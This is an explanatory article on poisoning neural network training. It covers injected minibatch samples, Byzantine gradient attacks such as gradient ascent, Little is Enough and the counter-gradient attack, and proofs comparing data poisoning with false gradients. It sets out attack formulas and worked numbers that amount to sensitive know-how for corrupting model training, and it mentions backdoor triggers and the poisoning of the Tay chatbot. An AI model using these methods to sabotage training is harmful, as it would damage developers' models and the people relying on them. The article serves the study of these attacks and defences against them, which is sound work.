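# Poisoning neural network training by adding samples to minibatches

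## What changes when an attacker adds samples to a training batch?

Data poisoning means manipulating a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. The attacker contributes examples without breaking into the model, and the developer damages the model by training on them as usual, together with everyone else's. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms.

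In much of the work since then, the attacker poisons a dataset before training begins. A stronger attacker follows the training as it runs and adds a few samples to each small batch the neural network learns from, choosing them to suit the network's current state. If the samples are good enough, this attacker can control the network almost directly.

### One step of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. In an image classifier, the input $x$ is a picture and the output is a score for each possible label. A loss function $L$ measures how far the output is from the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving all the weights slightly against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that sample.

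Computing the gradient over the whole dataset before every move would be slow. The learner instead draws a small random set of samples, called a minibatch or simply a batch, averages their gradients and moves against the average. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(h_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $h_{\theta_t}$ is the network with its weights at step $t$, $n$ is the number of samples in the batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Training repeats this step many times, with a new batch each time.

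Now let a batch hold 99 honest samples, whose gradients average $\bar g$, and one sample from an attacker, whose gradient is $g_p$. The learner moves against

$$\frac{99\,\bar g + g_p}{100} = 0.99\,\bar g + 0.01\,g_p .$$

If the injected gradient is about as long as an honest one, it hardly matters. But averaging puts no cap on its length. With $g_p = -99\,\bar g$ the sum is zero and the weights stay where they are; with anything longer in that direction, the network moves uphill and gets worse on honest data. To make the average equal any vector $v$ at all, the attacker needs $g_p = 100v - 99\bar g$. When the attacker supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the batch and every injected sample has the same gradient, the requirement becomes

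$$g_p = \frac{v - (1-\alpha)\,\bar g}{\alpha},$$

so at 10 per cent a gradient nine times the honest average is enough to cancel it.

Whether an attacker can find a sample with the required gradient depends on which values the learner accepts. Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $y$ as $wx$, with the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. Its gradient is $(wx-y)x$. Suppose $w$ is currently 1 and the gradients of 99 honest samples average 0.2, so one added sample needs a gradient of −19.8 to cancel them. If the attacker may submit any numbers, the sample $x = 1$, $y = 20.8$ has this gradient and can halt training. If the learner accepts only values between 0 and 1, the lowest possible gradient is −0.25 (at $x = 0.5$, $y = 1$), which only reduces the average from 0.2 to 0.1955.

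No such simple bound exists for a deep network. The gradient in each layer depends on the other layers, and a valid picture can have a far larger gradient than a typical one. But the attacker has to get the gradient's direction right in every coordinate at once. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) attacked a network with 1.6 million weights through pictures of only 3,072 numbers each. They report that poisoning as little as 1 per cent of the samples could reduce the network to random guessing, under assumptions that heavily favour the attacker.

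### Sending samples and sending gradients

In some training systems, several machines or phones each compute a gradient on their own data and send only the gradient to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant can send any vector they like instead. This is called a gradient attack, or a Byzantine attack after a standard model of faults in distributed computing. NIST classifies such false updates as "model poisoning". In the example above, the malicious participant can send $-99\,\bar g$ directly, while a data poisoner has to find a sample that produces it.

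*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the handicap with the function $\max(x, y)$. Its derivative with respect to either argument is always 0 or 1, so no input can produce a derivative of 7, but a gradient attacker can send 7 anyway. For years it was unclear how much this handicap limits an attacker. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed as an open question whether there are scenarios in which the two attacks are not equivalent. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) then proved them essentially equivalent for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which deep networks do not have.

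### What the attacker wants

The most serious attacks aim to make the model useless. These are called availability attacks, though some researchers define the term more strictly than others. NIST applies it to indiscriminate degradation in general and cites earlier data-poisoning attacks of this type on neural networks. Shejwalkar and colleagues include even a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to around 80, because a competitor could profit from it and the victim, with no benchmark to compare against, might never notice. Bouaziz and colleagues require accuracy to fall to the level of guessing, which is 10 per cent on the dataset they used, CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They claim to have shown the first availability attack on a neural network by data poisoning, but this is true only under their strict definition. They say earlier poisoning either reduced performance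 only slightly or needed at least 80 per cent of the data.

A slow-down attack leaves the developer with a usable model but makes training take more time and computing power, which adds significant expense for a large model.

An integrity attack tries to cause particular mistakes in a model that otherwise works. The attacker may want the model to misread one chosen input. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Venomave, which makes a speech recogniser mishear one person's utterance of one digit. Or the attacker may plant a backdoor, so that the model errs whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls integrity the "much more modest goal", because only a few predictions have to change. A successful backdoor made from a handful of samples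 is therefore weak evidence that a handful could wreck the whole model.

### Four things that separate one attacker from another

Knowledge of the weights matters because a sample's gradient depends on the current $\theta$, so a picture that strongly disrupts training at one step may be harmless a thousand steps later. NIST calls attackers white-box if they know everything, including the training data, black-box if they know next to nothing, and grey-box if they are anywhere in between.

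The samples an attacker needs depend on how often they can intervene. An attacker who can add samples at every step needs only samples that work against the network's current weights, while one who must supply all the samples before training starts needs them to work against all the weights the network will pass through. The second attacker has to guess those weights, usually by simulating the training on their own model.

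The feasible set contains the samples the attacker may submit, and can be as wide as all arrays of numbers or as narrow as small changes to real photographs. Sometimes the attacker does not choose the labels. For example, anyone can upload a file to a malware-analysis service, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it.

The last factor is the poisoned fraction $\alpha$, the attacker's share of the batch after injection. As the arithmetic above shows, a larger $\alpha$ shortens the gradient the attacker needs, which may make it easier to attain. The share a real attacker could achieve depends on the system and is contested.

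These four factors do not vary independently in the literature. Studies of gradient attacks typically assume that the attacker knows the weights, acts at every step, and often sees the honest gradients too. Studies of data poisoning on neural networks typically allow a single intervention. Gradient attacks turned out to be far more destructive, but because of these differences it was hard to tell whether the cause was the use of arbitrary vectors or the attacker's better access.

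### The attacker who acts at every step

Bouaziz and colleagues try to remove that confusion by giving both attackers the same access. They model training as a set of "gradient generation units", which can be training samples, machines or user accounts, depending on the level of detail. At each step every unit sends one message, an aggregation rule combines the messages, and an update rule changes the weights. The message is a data sample in ordinary centralised training, where the learner computes the gradient, and a gradient in distributed training. An attacker who controls some of the units is therefore a data poisoner if the system accepts samples and a gradient attacker if it accepts gradients. The two attackers need not differ in any other way.

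The threat model, meaning the exact list of what the attacker knows and may do, is as follows:

- The attacker knows the current weights $\theta_t$, the update rule (SGD or another optimiser), the aggregation rule and the way the system collects its messages.
- The attacker does not see the honest batch.
- The attacker holds an auxiliary dataset from the same distribution as the training data.
- At every step the attacker crafts new messages and appends them to the honest batch, up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined batch. The experiments run from 1 to 48 per cent; next to 99 honest samples, that means from 1 to about 91 injected ones.
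- The attacker submits only members of the feasible set. For images this means whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label from the list of classes. The picture need not look like anything, and the label need not fit it.

The attacker tries to carry out an availability attack or, failing that, to slow training down. A further experiment removes the limit on pixel values to test how much that limit hinders the attacker.

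In NIST's vocabulary this is a grey-box attacker, because the training data stay hidden. The auxiliary dataset largely makes up for that. The attacker draws a batch from it, computes the average gradient $\hat g$ and uses this in place of the unknown $\bar g$. If the attacker of the earlier example injects a gradient of $-99\,\hat g$, the learner moves against $0.99(\bar g - \hat g)$. This is proportional to the difference between the average gradients of two random draws from the same source, which averages out to zero over many steps. The estimate therefore does not have to be perfect. In the preprint of their study, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) remark that the size of the auxiliary dataset seemed to matter little once it was sufficient. They did not test an auxiliary dataset from a different distribution, for which the difference would not average out.

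When both attacks have the same access, the difference between them is the set of gradients that permitted samples can produce. Bouaziz and colleagues expected the gap in destructive power to shrink considerably under these conditions. They call theirs "an impractical threat model for now" and name four assumptions that later work should relax: the matching auxiliary data, the access to the weights, the loose feasible set and the unlimited number of interventions. Security researchers accept this type of worst-case analysis because a defence that holds against the strongest attacker also holds against weaker ones. But an attack that succeeds with all these advantages is little evidence that someone who lacks two or three of them could destroy a model.

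### Which real systems come close

Federated learning seems like the natural setting for an attacker who adds samples to a training batch. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, each participant trains it briefly on private data and returns the change in the weights, and the server averages the changes. Google's keyboard app uses this method for next-word prediction. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a participant may control the data, the labels and the update while seeing only a small part of the training data.

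Shejwalkar and colleagues argue persuasively that combining full knowledge of the model with poisoned samples makes little sense there. An attacker who only feeds bad data to an app does not see the model being trained, and querying the model the app uses for predictions does not help, because it is a different one. To see the weights, the attacker would have to break into the device, and could then send a false update directly. That attack is stronger, so the attacker would have no reason to poison samples.

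The attacker also can't count on acting at every step. Networks of phones have thousands to billions of members, and the server picks a few for each round. If one participant in a thousand is malicious and the server picks 50, a malicious one turns up in roughly one round out of twenty. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) makes a similar point about attacks that depend on repeated poisoning. Federations of banks or hospitals differ because they have at most a hundred or so members, all of which take part in every round. Contracts and professionally maintained software make these federations harder to attack, and a member willing to cheat could again send a false update.

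Poisoning step by step is the attacker's best option only where outsiders can see the current weights and the operator insists on computing the gradients itself. Services that keep training on what users submit meet the second condition. NIST lists three that attackers have poisoned in practice. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it had learned from Twitter users for less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family until the system misclassified it. In each case the attackers could watch the released system and try again, so they weren't limited to a single intervention.

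They still worked without most of what Bouaziz and colleagues assume an attacker has. A user of such a service sees its outputs but not its weights, and does not control when a submission enters training or which other samples share its batch. An attacker who can intercept the data stream, as Goldblum and colleagues describe for models that learn continuously, would control the timing but would still need to get the weights some other way.

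## Which false gradients stop a network from learning?

A poisoned sample affects training only through its gradient, so the attacker has to choose a target gradient before searching for a sample that produces it. Research on gradient attacks, in which participants called workers send their gradients directly, established long ago which gradients work against a learner that averages them.

### One worker controls the average

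Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, consider a server that receives vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ from $n$ workers and combines them as $\lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$, where none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. The plain average is the case in which every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$. Their Lemma 1 states that a single malicious worker can make the result equal any vector $U$. If the attacker is worker $n$, the vector to send is

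$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

The proof takes one line. The server multiplies this vector by $\lambda_n$, which gives $U$ minus the other workers' contributions, and then adds those contributions back, which leaves $U$. Giving workers different weights doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero, and that requires identifying the attacker.

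To hit $U$ exactly, the attacker must know what the others send, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does know this. In the study by Bouaziz and colleagues, the attacker has only an estimate $\hat g$ of the honest mean $g$, so it misses any target by $(1-\alpha)(g - \hat g)$, the same error as in the earlier attempt to halt training. A small $\alpha$ magnifies the error in the message, but averaging shrinks it by the same factor, so the miss never exceeds the error of the estimate.

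### How long the false gradient has to be

If the attacker's gradients average $p$, the batch mean is $(1-\alpha)g + \alpha p$. By the earlier arithmetic it is zero, and training halts, when

$$p = -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g ,$$

and it is $-g$, which sends the network uphill as fast as it would have gone downhill, when

$$p = -\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g .$$

| Poisoned fraction $\alpha$ | $p$ that halts training | $p$ that fully reverses it |
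|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $-99\,g$ | $-199\,g$ |
| 0.05 | $-19\,g$ | $-39\,g$ |
| 0.10 | $-9\,g$ | $-19\,g$ |
| 0.20 | $-4\,g$ | $-9\,g$ |
| 0.48 | $-1.08\,g$ | $-3.17\,g$ |

The lemma requires no minimum fraction of malicious vectors. One in a million would be enough if it were about a million times as long as the honest mean.

An attacker who wants to do harm need not go as far as full reversal. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, point out that gradient descent makes progress only if the inner product of the combined vector and the true gradient is not negative. (The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) If it is negative, a small step raises the loss. For the average, this happens as soon as

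$$\langle p, g\rangle < -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\lVert g\rVert^2 ,$$

so the halting value is also the threshold for going uphill.

Only the part of $p$ that points against $g$ counts towards this threshold, so if $p$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with $-g$, the length given in the table must be multiplied by $1/\cos\varphi$. At 1 per cent, a vector with a cosine of 0.1 needs to be 990 times as long as the honest mean. The network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million weights, and in a space with that many dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0008 in absolute value. A random vector with a cosine of 0.0008 to $-g$ would need to be more than 100,000 times as long as $g$.

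None of this constrains a gradient attacker, who can multiply a vector by any constant before sending it. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of all the honest gradients multiplied by $10^{20}$, and averaging failed. It also failed when the six sent noise with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate, which required no knowledge of the other gradients. The inner product predicts only the effect of a small step. A long enough step in almost any direction takes the weights to a region where the gradient at the starting point doesn't predict the loss.

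A data poisoner cannot scale a gradient directly, because the learner computes it from the sample and the current weights. Submitting the same sample many times raises $\alpha$ but leaves $p$ unchanged. Making the label more wrong also soon stops helping. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output scores has length at most $\sqrt 2$. It approaches this limit when the network is certain of one label and the sample carries another. Any further increase in the gradient's length has to come from the layers before the output, which the attacker can influence only through the picture, whose pixel values cannot exceed 255.

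The figures in the table overstate the difficulty somewhat, because they are multiples of the honest *mean*. Honest gradients point in different directions and partly cancel, so their mean is usually shorter than a typical honest gradient. The gap widens as training converges, because the mean approaches zero while the gradients of individual samples still vary. A sample whose gradient is 99 times as long as the mean may therefore be much less extreme than it sounds, particularly late in training. The poisoner still has to find a picture whose long gradient also points the right way.

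### Gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues model their poisoned samples on three gradient attacks. Two of them specify only the direction of the poisoned batch mean. In practice the attacker computes them from the auxiliary data, so $g$ in the formulas below is an estimate.

Gradient ascent makes the batch mean point exactly opposite to the honest mean. Stated as a condition on the cosine of the angle between them, this is

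$$\cos\big((1-\alpha)g + \alpha p,\; g\big) = -1 .$$

The vectors that satisfy this condition are $p = -\frac{1-\alpha+\lambda}{\alpha}\,g$ for any $\lambda > 0$. Under SGD, the expected update becomes $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\lambda g$, an ordinary training step with the wrong sign. The network moves uphill faster as $\lambda$ grows, and the full reversal in the table is the case $\lambda = 1$.

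The orthogonal gradient puts the batch mean at a right angle to the honest mean:

$$\langle (1-\alpha)g + \alpha p,\; g\rangle = 0 .$$

Here $p$ must have exactly the halting component, $-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}g$, and may have any component at right angles to $g$. Without a component at right angles, the weights stay in place apart from the estimation error; with one, they move sideways on the loss surface. To a first approximation the loss doesn't change, and Bouaziz and colleagues expected training to stall. The approximation is inaccurate when the sideways steps are long, and the attack can then do more damage than its definition suggests.

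At 1 per cent, both attacks need a vector at least 99 times as long as the honest mean. A server that compares the vectors it receives can easily spot one that long and discard it.

### Little is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, designed an attack for servers that do make this comparison. Honest workers disagree with one another because they train on different data. A false vector that differs from the mean by no more than honest workers commonly do is hard to tell from theirs, and if the attacker applies the same small bias to every coordinate in every round, the bias adds up. In coordinate $j$, where the honest values have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, all the malicious workers send

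$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

They can estimate both quantities from their own data alone. In the original attack the workers return updated weights instead of gradients, but the arithmetic is the same.

Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ by a fixed rule aimed at servers that rely on values near the median. With 24 malicious workers out of 50, the attacker needs two honest workers to send values beyond the false one. Those two and the 24 malicious workers make a majority of 26, so the median falls at the false value. Two out of 50 is 4 per cent, and in a normal distribution 4 per cent of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so $z = 1.75$.

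The version that Bouaziz and colleagues use subtracts the deviation, $p = g - z\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations across the gradients of individual auxiliary samples. Take a model with three weights and suppose that

$$g = (0.4,\; -0.2,\; 0.1), \qquad \sigma = (1,\; 0.5,\; 2).$$

With $z = 1.5$ the attacker sends $p = (-1.1,\; -0.95,\; -2.9)$. No coordinate looks odd by itself: if the honest values are normally distributed, about one in fifteen lies even farther out on the same side. Under plain averaging the batch mean is

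$$(1-\alpha)g + \alpha(g - z\sigma) = g - \alpha z\,\sigma ,$$

which at $\alpha = 0.1$ comes to $(0.25,\; -0.275,\; -0.2)$. The first coordinate has shrunk, the second has grown and the third has changed sign. The inner product with $g$ has fallen from 0.21 to 0.135, so the network still learns, only more slowly. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the batch mean is $(0.385,\; -0.2075,\; 0.07)$ and the attack is barely noticeable.

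Baruch and colleagues found this weakness themselves. They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 12 malicious workers out of 51 and $z = 1.5$. Averaging with no defence withstood the attack better than any of the robust rules they tried, because it diluted the bias to $1.5 \times 0.24 = 0.36$ standard deviations. They call this result ironic but expected, because 76 per cent of the workers were honest. They add that a server still can't rely on averaging, because cruder attacks defeat it. They suggest that the attacker use one worker for a crude attack, in case the server averages, and the rest for Little is Enough.

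Only dilution by honest workers' gradients protected the network. When Baruch and colleagues shifted every worker's gradients on CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation cut the best accuracy from 59.6 to 28.4 per cent, and 1.5 standard deviations cut it to 17.5. On MNIST, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations cut it less, from 96.1 to 77.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 being the harder task, on which honest workers' gradients vary more and so allow an attacker larger shifts.

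To achieve an undiluted shift through a small fraction of a batch, the attacker has to raise $z$. In the three-weight example the batch mean points uphill once $\alpha z$ exceeds 0.42, which means $z > 4.2$ at 10 per cent and $z > 42$ at 1 per cent. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore drop the fixed rule. As Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had done in 2021, they pick the multiplier that moves the combined vector the most:

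$$z^{max} \in \arg\max_{z>0}\; \big\lVert \mathrm{Agg}(S^a \cup \{g - z\sigma\}) - \mathrm{Agg}(S^a) \big\rVert .$$

$S^a$ is the set of auxiliary gradients, $\mathrm{Agg}$ is the learner's aggregation rule, and the set in braces contains as many copies of the false gradient as the attacker may inject. In effect, the attacker tests the attack using the auxiliary gradients in place of the honest batch.

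The best multiplier $z$ depends on the server's aggregation rule. Suppose a server discards every gradient farther than 3 from the honest mean. In the example, $\sigma$ has a length of about 2.29, so the false gradient gets through only up to $z = 1.31$. That value is the best choice, and the attack stays inconspicuous. Averaging discards nothing, so the shift, $\alpha z \lVert\sigma\rVert$, grows with $z$ without limit. The published formula sets no upper limit on $z$ either, so the attack's strength then depends on where the attacker's search stops. If $z$ is large, the false gradient is so long that Little is Enough becomes a different attack.

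This attack still differs from gradient ascent in its direction. The entries of $\sigma$ are never negative, so subtracting $\alpha z\sigma$ from the batch mean pushes every weight upwards at every step, most strongly the weights whose gradients vary most between samples. This push may or may not oppose the honest gradient. In the example it does, because the positive entries of $g$ coincide with the larger deviations. If the negative second entry had dominated, the attack would have pushed the network in the direction it was already moving, and could have done harm only by making it overshoot.

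### What direct attacks do to a network that averages

Bouaziz and colleagues first ran the three attacks with false gradients, then with samples. They trained their image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, at the learning rate that works best without an attack. They tested SGD and Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Each result comes from four runs with different initial weights and data splits.

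With averaging, the network failed to learn under all three attacks, with both optimisers and at all seven poisoned fractions from 0.01 to 0.48. Its best validation accuracy stayed between 9.8 and 10.3 per cent, about the level of guessing. Without an attack, it reached 67.1 per cent with Adam.

These figures are the *best* accuracy at any point in training, so the developer could not have recovered a usable model by going back to an earlier version. They do not show how each attack worked, because the attacks began before the network had learned anything, and a network with random initial weights also scores about 10 per cent. An orthogonal gradient that merely froze the weights would get the same score as gradient ascent that moved them to much worse values. The experiment also does not establish that either attack would have ruined a network that was already trained.

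The poisoned fraction made no difference, as the lemma predicts. An attacker with 1 per cent of the batch can compensate with a longer vector, with no drawback. For Little is Enough, the adaptive multiplier must have produced most of the effect at low fractions, since a fixed $z$ of 1.5 would have shifted the average by only 0.015 standard deviations at 1 per cent. Adam limits the effect of a gradient's length, but it offered no protection because rescaling a reversed gradient does not correct its direction. The results depend on averaging the gradients. At low fractions, some of the attacks largely fail against MultiKrum, a rule that discards outlying gradients.

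Baruch and colleagues consider attacks that only prevent learning "not very interesting", because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the operator is bound to notice. A developer whose accuracy stays at 10 per cent knows within a few epochs that something is wrong and can start excluding participants. Total failure is still a convenient benchmark for comparing the two kinds of attacker. Bouaziz and colleagues call the gradient attacks a "topline" for their data poisoning, because a sample that imitates a false gradient should do at most as much damage as the false gradient itself. Under averaging, the gradient attacks prevented learning completely at every fraction tested, so wherever poisoned samples do less damage, it is because they cannot reproduce the false gradient.

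## Is poisoned data provably as strong as false gradients?

A poisoned sample that cannot reproduce a given false gradient might still do as much harm, since many sequences of steps lead to the same damaged model. Three theoretical papers compare the two kinds of attacker, each using a different measure of harm. Poisoning is as strong as false gradients when harm is measured by the final model or by the loss that the best learner can still guarantee, but not when it is measured by the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. All three papers study distributed learning, in which each participant holds a dataset, and their main theorems do not cover an ordinary deep network.

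### Reaching the same final model

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* deals with personalised federated learning. Each user $n$ trains a model of their own, $\theta_n$, on a private dataset $D_n$, while a server keeps a common model $\rho$. Together they minimise

$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum measures how badly each user's model fits that user's data. The second pulls each model towards the common one, with strength $\lambda$. At each step, each user sends the server only the gradient of their term in the second sum, $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$, so their data affect the common model only through $\theta_n$.

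Between a gradient attack and data poisoning lies a model attack, in which the attacker invents a local model and sends the gradients that follow from it. Theorem 1 states that gradient attacks and data poisoning can reach the same common models, given five assumptions:

- Every user's loss is convex.
- The learning rate is constant.
- The pull is the squared distance above, the plain distance, or a smoothed version of the plain distance.
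- The gradient attack converges, meaning that the vectors it sends settle towards a limit.
- The system has a property called local PAC* learning (from "probably approximately correct"). If a user generates enough data from some preferred model, the user's own model ends up as close to it as desired, with probability as near to 1 as desired, whatever data the others hold.

When the other users' data is fixed, a converging gradient attack can drive $\rho$ to a target model $\theta^\dagger$ if and only if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some dataset brings the optimal common model within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\dagger$.

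The hard direction of the proof turns a gradient attack into a model attack and then into a dataset. Take ten users whose models have a single weight and predict $y$ as $\theta x$. Nine are honest and have so much data that their models stay at 0. The tenth is an attacker who wants the common model $\rho$ to be 1. At $\rho = 1$ the honest gradients add up to $18\lambda$, so the attacker's false gradients must converge to $-18\lambda$ to keep it there. A user whose local model is 10 would send the same gradient, because $2\lambda(1-10) = -18\lambda$. The attacker can therefore claim a local model of 10 from the start, and the common model settles at the average of nine 0s and one 10, which is 1. In general, the attacker claims the model $\theta^\dagger - g^\infty/2\lambda$, where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target for the common model and $g^\infty$ is the limit of the false gradients. Convexity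 ensures that the point where all the gradients cancel is a global minimum.

The attacker turns the false model, here $y = 10x$, into a dataset by using it to label inputs, and relies on local PAC* learning. When $\lambda = 1$, every input is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, 100 samples bring the attacker's own model to 9.82 and the common model to 0.98. With 1,000 samples, the common model reaches 0.998. The reverse direction is easier, because a poisoned dataset produces a local model, and the attacker could have sent that model's gradients directly.

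The attacker can use fewer samples if they are more extreme. In the example, the single sample $x = 1$, $y = 28$ also puts the common model at 1. For linear regression, the researchers prove that one sample is enough to hit any target exactly under the squared pull. But the required input grows in proportion to the number of users $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$, so a basic outlier check could catch it. Alternatively, the attacker can spread the attack over on the order of $N^2$ samples with inputs of normal size.

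The equivalence therefore concerns which models an attacker can reach and does not limit how much data the attacker needs. Local PAC* learning holds in this system partly because each user's loss is a *sum* over samples, so a user with enough data can outweigh everyone else. An attacker who supplies 1 per cent of every batch cannot do this, because the learner averages the batch and the attacker's share stays at 1 per cent. However, the attacker in the theorem fixes the dataset before training starts and can still reach any model that an attacker who reacts at every step could reach.

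### The counter-gradient attack

The same paper introduces a gradient attack that needs no view of the other users' messages. The server's last update reveals what the others sent, because the attacker can subtract its own contribution:

$$\hat g^{\,t} = \frac{\rho^{t-1} - \rho^{t}}{\eta} - g_s^{\,t-1} .$$

Here $g_s^{\,t-1}$ is the attacker's previous vector and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker then sends the vector that would take the common model straight to the target if the others repeated their previous gradients. For the squared pull, this vector is $(\rho^t - \theta^\dagger)/\eta - \hat g^{\,t}$. For smooth convex losses and a small enough learning rate, the others' gradients change slowly between steps, and the common model provably converges to the target. If honest gradients came from a fresh random batch each time, the previous step's sum would be a noisier estimate of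 the current one.

One test of the attack used MNIST with ten honest users, each holding 6,000 images. The target model read each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0, so its accuracy was zero. The attack succeeded when the system used the squared distance and failed when it used the plain distance. The gradient of the plain distance is never longer than $\lambda$, however far away the local model is, so the server can ignore any longer vector and no single user can outweigh ten others.

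The researchers then turned the attack on the squared-distance system into poisoned data. They generated random images, moved them close to the boundaries where the false model assigns the labels equal probability, and labelled them with that model. They chose images near the boundaries because these give the most information about where the boundaries lie. With 2,000 such images, one for every 30 honest ones, they achieved the complete relabelling. These images contained values outside the valid pixel range. In this convex problem, images restricted to valid values worked equally well, but the attack needed many more of them.

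### Why the argument fails for a deep network

Local PAC* learning requires data to determine one particular set of weights, which is impossible in a deep network. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. However many samples the attacker labels with a false network, they fit rearranged versions of that network equally well. The server compares weights rather than functions, so a rearranged version may pull the common model toward entirely different weights. The step from false model to dataset therefore fails for deep networks.

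The step from false gradients to a false model is also unjustified without convexity, because a point where the gradients cancel may not be a global minimum. Training could settle at a different point when the attacker replaces the false gradients with a fixed model. Because of these two gaps, the proof doesn't establish that poisoning is as strong as a gradient attack on a deep network, but the gaps don't show that it is weaker either.

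An attack on the last layer alone is still a convex problem. If the earlier layers are trained and fixed, they turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the last layer performs linear or logistic regression on those numbers. The researchers prove that both kinds of regression satisfy local PAC* learning, so the theorem applies with embeddings in place of pictures. They also report a successful counter-gradient attack on the last layer of a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. To carry out this attack by poisoning, the attacker would need a picture that produces each required embedding. The researchers suggest that a generative network could supply these pictures in some applications.

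The equivalence also implies a limit on every possible defence in the personalised setting. If $F$ of $N$ users poison their data, no learning algorithm can guarantee that the common model's distance from the honest average will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between two honest users. With 10 poisoners among 100 users, the limit is one ninth of that disagreement.

### How low the loss can go

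Disagreement between honest participants also determines the damage in Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. They ask how close the best possible algorithm can get to the lowest loss on honest data, and find that the answer is of the same order for both kinds of attacker:

$$Q(\hat\theta) - Q^* \;\sim\; \frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu} .$$

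$Q$ is the average loss of the honest workers, $Q^*$ is its minimum, and $\hat\theta$ is the model that training produces. Of the $n$ workers, $f$ are corrupt, and $f$ must be less than half of $n$. The quantity $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest workers differ: at every $\theta$, it bounds the average squared distance between one honest worker's expected gradient and the mean of them all. The constant $\mu$ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

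$$\lVert \nabla Q(\theta)\rVert^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(Q(\theta) - Q^*\big),$$

which requires the loss to keep a slope wherever it is above its minimum. Some non-convex functions satisfy this condition, but it rules out the flat points above the minimum that a deep network can have. The proof also assumes that gradients change smoothly and that the variance of single-sample gradients is bounded.

The lower bound comes from a case in which the server cannot identify the corrupt workers. Suppose ten workers want to estimate an average, eight of them report 0 and two report 1, and the server knows that two workers are corrupt. If the corrupt workers are the two reporting 1, the honest average is 0. If they are two of the eight reporting 0, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them. The corrupt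 workers cause this error with ordinary data.

For the upper bound, Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse an algorithm in which workers smooth their gradients over time and the server drops the most extreme values in every coordinate before averaging. The algorithm reaches the same order of loss even when corrupt workers send arbitrary vectors, provided $f$ is bounded away from half. An attacker who crafts new samples at every step is at least as strong as one with fixed poisoned data and weaker than one who sends arbitrary vectors, so the same order applies to this attacker.

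However, "the same order" allows for a large constant factor. For 100 workers of whom 10 are corrupt, the constants in the two proofs put the unavoidable loss between about 0.03 and 3.8 times $\zeta^2/\mu$, so a gradient attacker could do a hundred times more harm than a poisoner without contradicting the theorem. The upper bound also requires a server that filters what it receives. Against plain averaging, a gradient attacker can do unlimited damage, and the theorem does not establish how much of it a poisoner could match.

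If all honest workers draw from the same distribution, $\zeta$ is zero and the permanent damage disappears. The attackers can then only slow training down. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, the best algorithm needs a number of steps of at least order

$$\frac{1+f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu\varepsilon} + \frac{L}{\mu}\log\frac{Q_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of single-sample gradients, $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $Q_0$ is the excess loss at the start. The algorithm matches this under arbitrary false vectors, except for an extra factor $L/\mu$ in the first term. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that this factor is unavoidable for the losses they consider.

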